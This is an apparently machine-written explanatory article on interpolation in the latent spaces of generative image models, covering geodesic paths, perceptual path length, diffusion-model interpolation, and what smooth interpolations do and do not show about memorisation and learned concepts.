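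The decoded curve has a length of 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1. To change the brightness by 0.1 at every step, the program would decode z = 0, then 0.4, then points 0.025 apart up to 0.6, and finally 1. The jump in the first row therefore came from the spacing of the points, and the decoder can produce every brightness in between.

### Shortest paths

With two or more latent coordinates, the path can also go around a steep region. Suppose a decoder has two latent coordinates and three pixels. The first two pixels copy the coordinates. The third is 0 except inside a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin, where it rises like a cone to 2. The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) goes over the cone, and its decoded length is about 5.1. A path around the foot of the cone is about 2.3 long.

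Arvanitidis and colleagues use the shortest decoded curve as the interpolation. Their variational autoencoder computes an average μ and a spread σ for every pixel, and the metric includes both:

M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The second term makes a path longer where the decoder's uncertainty rises, so shortest paths tend to stay near the training data. This works only if the decoder's spread is large away from the data. An ordinary network's estimates of the spread there are arbitrary, so the method uses a network whose spread grows with distance from the data. Many autoencoders use a fixed spread everywhere, which makes the second term zero.

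On an autoencoder trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, the straight path switched abruptly from one digit to the other, while the shortest path changed more gradually. Distances along shortest paths were also better than ordinary latent distances for grouping digits. For 0, 1 and 2, they raised an accuracy measure from 78% to 94%.

Struski, Tabor and colleagues (2019), in *Realism Index*, also steer the path away from regions where images are likely to be unrealistic, by treating distances there as longer. They judge realism using either the latent distribution or a separate image-recognition network.

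These paths take far more computation to find than straight ones. Arvanitidis and colleagues solve a system of differential equations that involves derivatives of the metric, which require second derivatives of the decoder. For a generator with 512 latent coordinates and colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the Jacobian alone would have about 1.6 billion entries. In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) instead start with a straight line and gradually bend it to reduce its decoded length. This needs no second derivatives but doesn't guarantee the shortest path.

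Michelis and Becker measured how much they could shorten paths in a small autoencoder of handwritten digits by replacing straight lines with curves. They chose lines that ran in the direction of fastest image change, expecting these to be the worst cases. The curves were 10.2% shorter on average, but the reduction varied greatly by region. A few hand-picked rows of interpolated images can therefore make one model look smoother than another only because its lines cross easier regions.

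### Perceptual path length

*StyleGAN*, a well-known family of face generators, comes with a measure of smoothness that avoids the Jacobian. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced it as perceptual path length. The program picks two random latent vectors and a random point t on the path between them, decodes that point and one just beyond it, and compares the images:

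average of d(G(z(t)), G(z(t + ε))) / ε²

Here G is the generator and d is LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives a version with a spherical path and an ε of 0.0001.

Despite its name, the measure is closer to an average squared speed than to a length, because LPIPS is built from squared differences. If d is the squared change in brightness, the one-pixel decoder scores 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. A decoder whose brightness rises evenly from 0 to 1 scores 1, although both decoded curves have a length of 1. The measure therefore penalises sudden changes as well as long detours.

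*StyleGAN* first uses a mapping network to turn the random vector z into another vector, w. Paths between w vectors scored substantially lower than paths between z vectors, so the choice of latent space matters as well as the choice of path.

Each sample requires decoding only two images, but a reliable average needs many samples. The average also doesn't describe any particular row of pictures. A generator that drew the same face for every vector would get a perfect score of 0, so the measure is useful only alongside checks on quality and variety.

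Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, pursued a related goal by training *StyleGAN2* with a penalty that encourages latent steps of equal size to change the image by equal amounts, whatever their direction. They estimated the penalty without computing the full Jacobian and applied it only occasionally to save time. The penalty also made it much easier to find a latent vector for a given image, which helps when interpolating between photographs.

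### Four geometries on StyleGAN2

The shortest path between two images depends on how one measures the difference between images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of path on *StyleGAN2* generators. One was the straight latent path. The other three minimised the total squared change between neighbouring images, measured in pixels, in the internal features of an ordinary image classifier, or in those of a robust classifier. A robust classifier is trained to give the same answer despite small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

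| Geometry | What the images in between looked like |
|---|---|
| Straight latent path | Animals of unclear species, warped shapes, deformed textures |
| Pixel distance | Blends of mismatched attributes |
| Ordinary classifier features | More coherent, but with fading, shifts in lighting and sudden changes of class |
| Robust classifier features | Smooth changes, with a consistent species or face |

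An image with three pixels shows why pixel distance favours blends. Suppose a bright dot is in the first pixel at the start, (1, 0, 0), and in the third at the end, (0, 0, 1). Fading one dot out while the other fades in gives a path of length 1.41, which passes through (0.5, 0, 0.5), an image with two dim dots. Moving the dot through the middle pixel, (0, 1, 0), gives a path of length 2.83. If the generator can produce both sequences, minimising pixel distance selects the fade, although a person would probably find the moving dot more natural.

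Ordinary classifier features fail because image changes that people barely notice can alter them greatly, so a short path in these features need not look smooth. Zaher and colleagues argue that a robust classifier's features follow human perception more closely, but only for images similar to its training images.

Michelis and Becker give a more extreme example of how the distance measure affects the path. When they measured distance by the output of a digit classifier, the shortest path passed through as few digits as possible. A row of pictures drawn this way skips intermediate digits because the measure the researcher chose penalises them, and a different measure could include them.

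The researchers compared the four geometries by judging example pictures themselves. They also report the average LPIPS between neighbouring images on three kinds of path joining animal photographs and altered versions of them: 0.51 for linear paths, 0.48 for spherical paths and 0.07 for their own method. Their method should do well on this measure because it minimises something very similar. The linear and spherical figures are also surprisingly high, given that the same paper puts the photographs and their altered versions only about 0.24 apart. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

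Their full procedure, which also adjusts the endpoint to change a classifier's prediction, took 3.4 minutes for a 10-step path and 10.9 minutes for a 25-step path at 512 by 512 pixels on a high-end graphics processor. A straight path needs only one decoding per picture.

### Interpolation in diffusion models

A text-to-image diffusion model has no single latent vector that determines the picture. A researcher can interpolate the starting noise, the vectors that represent the prompt, or the unfinished image partway through denoising.

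*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) interpolates the starting noise along a spherical path. Its sampler can denoise without adding fresh randomness, so the starting noise alone determines the result. With a sampler that adds new noise at each step, neighbouring pictures could differ for reasons unrelated to the path. Vector length is also a bigger problem for diffusion models than for older generators. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, so a linear midpoint is about 53 standard deviations shorter than a typical starting vector. The denoiser would receive much weaker noise than it was trained to handle at the first step.

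*Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) describes a common way to interpolate between real photographs, which is to search for prompt vectors that reproduce each photograph and then interpolate between those vectors. The results are fairly smooth, and unlike a generative adversarial network, the diffusion model isn't limited to the kind of image in a narrow training set.

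*Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) instead runs the denoising process backwards to turn two photographs into partly noisy images, finds a path between them, and denoises the points along it. It starts with a spherical path and adjusts it so that the score, the denoiser's estimate of the direction towards more probable images, changes as little as possible. This method also requires choosing a noise level, unlike straight and curved paths in older generators.

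The largest of these recent tests, *Which Way from B to A* (Karris, Flores and colleagues, 2025), kept the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fixed and interpolated only the prompt vectors. The text encoder turns each prompt into a table of 77 rows, one for each token or padding token. The usual method interpolates each row of one table with the row in the same position in the other.

But the denoiser uses this table only through cross-attention, which gives the same result whatever order the rows are in. Suppose two prompts have the same rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but in opposite orders. Both produce the same picture, but interpolating row by row turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5) at the midpoint, which may produce a different picture. Karris and colleagues avoid this by pairing the rows to minimize the total squared distance between partners, a technique called optimal transport. In the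 example, this pairs identical rows, so the vectors don't move.

They tested 10,000 pairs of photo captions, divided into ten equal groups by how similar people had judged the corresponding photographs. For each pair they generated a row of pictures and averaged the LPIPS distance between neighbouring pictures. Optimal pairing gave significantly smoother rows than the usual method in the six most similar groups, but not in the four least similar. With 1,000 pairs in each group, even a small improvement can be statistically significant. In some of their examples, which they chose for their large differences, the other methods introduced objects that were in neither the first nor the last picture.

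This is good evidence for changing how one pairs the rows when the prompts are similar. It doesn't show that interpolating prompts works better than interpolating noise, because the noise never varied. Karris and colleagues cite earlier evidence that interpolating only the prompt gives poor results. The method doesn't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which processes the words and the image together.

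## What a smooth interpolation does and does not prove

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, interpolated between bedroom images that their network had generated. In one row, a room without a window gradually turned into a room with a giant window. They suggested that sharp transitions in such a row would be a sign that the model had memorised its training images, and that meaningful changes, such as an object appearing, would be a sign that it had learned useful representations.

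Later papers often reversed the first suggestion and treated smooth transitions as evidence against memorisation. *GANspection* (2019) calls them "some proof" that a generator has not just memorised images, and *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) presents its own smooth rows of interpolated images after citing Radford and colleagues on memorisation. Struski and colleagues describe this use of interpolation as common. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can memorise its training images and still produce smooth transitions.

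### Smooth rows without learning

A typical decoder consists of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as ReLU, which are all continuous. A small enough change in the latent vector therefore makes only a small change in the image, whatever the weights are. A decoder with random weights produces meaningless textures, but they too change gradually along a path. If the image seems to jump between two neighboring frames in a printed row, it changed quickly but continuously between them.

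A decoder that only cross-fades two stored photographs, a and b, also gives a smooth row:

image = (1 − w)a + w·b, where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2z − 1)/τ))

Here z is the latent coordinate, w is the share of photograph b, and τ sets how gradual the change is.

| z | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of b, τ = 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Share of b, τ = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

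Both decoders contain the same two photographs and nothing else, yet one gives a smooth row and the other a sharp one.

Viewers would probably notice the double image halfway through a cross-fade between two photographs. But a decoder could also store which points in the photographs correspond, such as the corners of the eyes, and move those points as it fades, as film-makers do when they morph one face into another. The faces in the middle could then look plausible and match nobody in the training data.

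*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) points out that interpolations can be visually appealing but don't measure how well a model generalises. It estimates the probability a model assigns to its training images and to a separate set of test images. For one generative adversarial network, the two estimates stayed nearly identical throughout training, which is evidence against memorisation.

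### Searching for copies

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) describes interpolation as a test in which the intermediate images should be both reasonable and original. A viewer can judge whether the images look reasonable, but must compare them with the training images to check that they are original.

The usual test for memorisation is to find each generated image's nearest neighbour, the training image that differs least from it pixel by pixel. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Shifting a picture by two pixels was enough to change its nearest neighbour, so a model that stored slightly altered copies of its training images could pass the test. Radford and colleagues avoided the test for this reason. They removed about 275,000 near-duplicates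 from their training data and showed bedrooms generated after a single pass through it, when memorisation was unlikely.

Two images can also be close in pixel distance without one being a copy of the other. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generated about a million images with 16 models trained on CIFAR-10. The images at very small distances from a training image were mostly blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many photographs. They therefore divided each distance by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. A distance of 0.07 is suspicious if almost every other training image is more than 0.2 away, but 0.06 is not if many other skies are equally close. With this correction they found copies of 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

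Similarity scores are easier to interpret alongside scores for real images that the model never saw. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) measures similarity with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Its generated images had an average similarity of 0.850 to their nearest training images, compared with 0.890 for held-out photographs. This is good evidence against widespread copying, but the average could hide rare copies. If 1% of the images were exact copies and the others averaged 0.8485, the overall average would still be 0.850. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) similarly warns that a model can behave differently in different regions of the data space, so a single global test can miss copying.

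### Counting duplicates

Arora and Zhang's test estimates how many different images a generator can produce. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If a generator produces N images with equal probability, a sample of about 1.18√N images has an even chance of containing a duplicate. They generate a batch, use a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and check by eye whether any are duplicates.

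For two generators of celebrity faces, a batch of 400 images had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang square the batch size to get a rough upper limit of 160,000 different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 training photographs. A third generator needed a batch of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, 50 pictures of cars or frogs were enough, which suggests about 2,500 of each.

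The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so these generators seem to lack variety rather than copy their training data. A smooth interpolation between two faces would reveal neither problem. The duplicate test can understate a generator's variety, because one that drew the same face 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would quickly produce duplicates. The test also worked poorly on variational autoencoders, because their blurry faces were hard to compare.

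### Extracting training images

Nasr and colleagues also looked for memorised photographs in Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each caption, with different starting noise. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the picture as probably memorised and compared it with the training data. They found 94 training images that met their numerical definition of a copy, and identified about a dozen more by eye.

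These are few images for 175 million attempts, but they prove that the model memorised some of its training data. Failing to extract an image would not prove that the model had not memorised it. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the search favoured such images. In a test using the same method, Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 of 1,000 heavily duplicated images. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data.

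In a similar test, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) found that removing near-duplicates from the training data reduced the number of potentially memorised images to about a fifth.

### When diffusion models memorise

A diffusion model that fit its training objective perfectly would memorise its training images and reproduce them when generating. The best possible denoiser for a finite training set returns a weighted average of the training images, giving more weight to those closer to the noisy input. As the noise decreases, the weights concentrate on a single image, much as the cross-fade became sharper when τ fell from 0.2 to 0.01.

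Real networks take time to approach this solution. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Good image quality took about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per photograph, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. This delay also occurred when every step used the whole training set, so it was not simply because the model saw each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first, while reproducing individual photographs requires a very irregular one.

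This result comes from small images, but other experiments support it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that several image and text diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, first generalised and then memorised as training continued. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of new images from one model rose from 34% with 512 training images to 100% with 1,024. For a larger model, it rose from 17% to 84%. All training runs were equally long, so each image in the smaller set was repeated more often, which explains part of the difference. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) predicted the model size at which memorisation took over by comparing the training losses of a memorising model and a generalising one.

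Standard quality scores may not reveal that a model has begun to copy its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, measured how far the generated images, as a group, were from the training images and from test images. The two distances stayed nearly equal even as their models began to copy.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes a stage between copying and generalising in which a model repeatedly generates the same images, even though they are not in its training data. A nearest-neighbour search would not flag these images, but counting duplicates could. Pham illustrates the stages with training points on a circle. With two points, the model reproduced them. With nine, it also produced new isolated points, and with 1,000 it could generate points all around the circle.

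Interpolating the starting noise of a fully memorised model would probably produce one training image for several frames, then switch suddenly to another. This prediction comes from the mathematics and not from an experiment, but it supports the original suggestion that sharp transitions can be a warning sign of memorisation.

Stable Diffusion is a harder case because it has memorised only a small part of its training data. For a memorised caption, many different starting noises lead to nearly the same picture. If the path between two of them stays among such noises, the row of interpolated images will hardly change, and its smoothness will be a result of memorisation. A row made with any other caption would not reveal the memorised picture.

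### Concepts and latent directions

The usual evidence for the second inference, that the latent space encodes meaningful concepts, is latent traversal. A researcher adds increasing multiples of one direction to a latent vector and decodes the results. The direction may be a single coordinate or a concept vector, like the one Brocki and Chung used to add a smile.

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* that correlated attributes, such as heavy make-up and lipstick, tend to change together. Suppose a model stores make-up in one coordinate and lipstick in another, and that 80% of people with heavy make-up wear lipstick, compared with 10% of the rest. The averages for the two groups are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.1). The make-up direction is the difference between them, (1, 0.7), so adding it also adds lipstick. Computing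 the difference separately for people with and without lipstick gives (1, 0) in both cases. A traversal that changes both attributes therefore doesn't show that the model confuses them, since the mixing may come from how the researcher calculated the direction.

*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) measured such correlations for 13 facial attributes. The direction for "attractive" correlated strongly with the direction for make-up and negatively with that for "male", so a traversal labelled "attractive" partly reflects the habits of the people photographed and of those who labelled the pictures. Directions found by other methods can mix attributes too. According to *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), changing the zoom in one generator also changed the lighting.

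Without labels, there is a more basic problem. Suppose z₁ controls smiling, z₂ controls age, and both are independent draws from a standard bell curve. We can define two new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The coordinates of u are also independent draws from a standard bell curve. A second decoder can convert u back to z and then apply the first decoder, so both generate the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u₁ by 1 changes both smiling and age, by 0.71 each. We can't tell from the training images alone which decoder has the right coordinates.

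Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2018. For any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many transformations mix the coordinates completely without changing the distribution of latent vectors or images. A model can still learn separate factors, but only if labels or built-in assumptions favour them. Confirming that it has learned them requires some outside knowledge of the factors.

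Selected examples make a direction look more reliable than it is. If one random direction in ten produces a change that a person can name, trying 100 directions will give about ten that could be shown in a figure. A better test would apply one direction to hundreds of random latent vectors and use classifiers to measure the change in many attributes, including those that should stay the same.

Radford and colleagues also tested the concept of a window more directly. They marked 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms, found 200 feature maps in the generator associated with windows, and switched those maps off. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. This is better evidence than an interpolation in which a window appears, because it links windows to particular parts of the network. Switching off 200 random feature maps would show how specific the effect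 is.

### Gaps in the data

Implausible images in the middle of an interpolation can lead readers to wrongly blame the model for a gap in the data. Suppose half the training photographs show cats and half show trucks. The latent space has no gaps and the decoder is continuous, so every path from a cat to a truck must pass through images that are neither.

A good model can narrow the transition between cats and trucks but cannot remove it. If one latent coordinate decides between them, and the change happens within an interval of width 0.01 around zero, only about 0.4% of random latent vectors will produce a mixture. Ten evenly spaced frames from −1 to 1 would show five cats followed by five trucks. Here the sharp transition is a sign of a good model, not of memorisation. To tell a good model from one that has memorised its training data, a researcher would have to check whether the cats and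 trucks are copies of training photographs.

A gap in the latent distribution is different because a path may be able to go around it. Struski and colleagues trained a face generator on latent vectors arranged roughly in a semicircle. Straight lines between the two ends crossed a region that training had hardly covered, and the faces there often had visible faults. Curved paths along the semicircle gave more realistic faces.

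### Uses that hold up

Interpolation is a good way to find places where a model's output changes abruptly. A program can measure the difference between neighbouring frames, decode the midpoint between the two that differ most, and repeat this on whichever half contains the larger change. Ten repetitions narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000. The researcher can then compare the images on either side of the change with the training data.

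Interpolation can also help compare two models, provided that both use the same endpoints, type of path and distance measure. Michelis and Becker suggest encoding random pairs of test images into both models and measuring how much a curve could shorten the straight path between each pair. They then compare only pairs for which the possible shortening is similar in both models, to avoid comparing one model's best path with the other's worst. In their example, three of 20 pairs qualified. The rule makes individual interpolations more comparable, but it may also discard the pairs on which the models differ most, so the comparison should also include the results for all 20 pairs.

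A third use is to alter images and measure the effect on a second model. Zaher and colleagues altered animal photographs by moving through a generator's latent space until a separate classifier assigned them to a different class. The table compares their method, which follows a path based on robust classifier features, with four earlier methods. The semantic margin is positive if an altered image lands among real images of the new class, as measured by robust features.

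| Method | Classifier changed its answer | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 0.05 |
| Zaher and colleagues | 95% | 0.74 |

REVISE changed the classifier's prediction most often but had the worst margin, so many of its images probably changed the prediction without turning one animal into another. The margin somewhat favours Zaher and colleagues' method, because both rely on robust features.

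A researcher can measure the change in the classifier's answer but may still not know what caused it. If an alteration adds both make-up and lipstick, the researcher would have to change each separately to find out which one changed the answer.

For a row of images to count as evidence about a model, the researcher should choose the endpoints at random and decide how many rows to make before looking at any of them. The report should give the path, the number of frames and the distance measure, and for a diffusion model the sampler and whatever stayed fixed. It should include the results for every row, alongside rows from an untrained copy of the decoder and a plain cross-fade between the same endpoints. A claim about memorisation also needs the nearest training image for each frame, with held-out images for comparison. If none of 100 randomly chosen rows contains an implausible image, we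 can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such rows do, but we can't infer such a limit from hand-picked rows.
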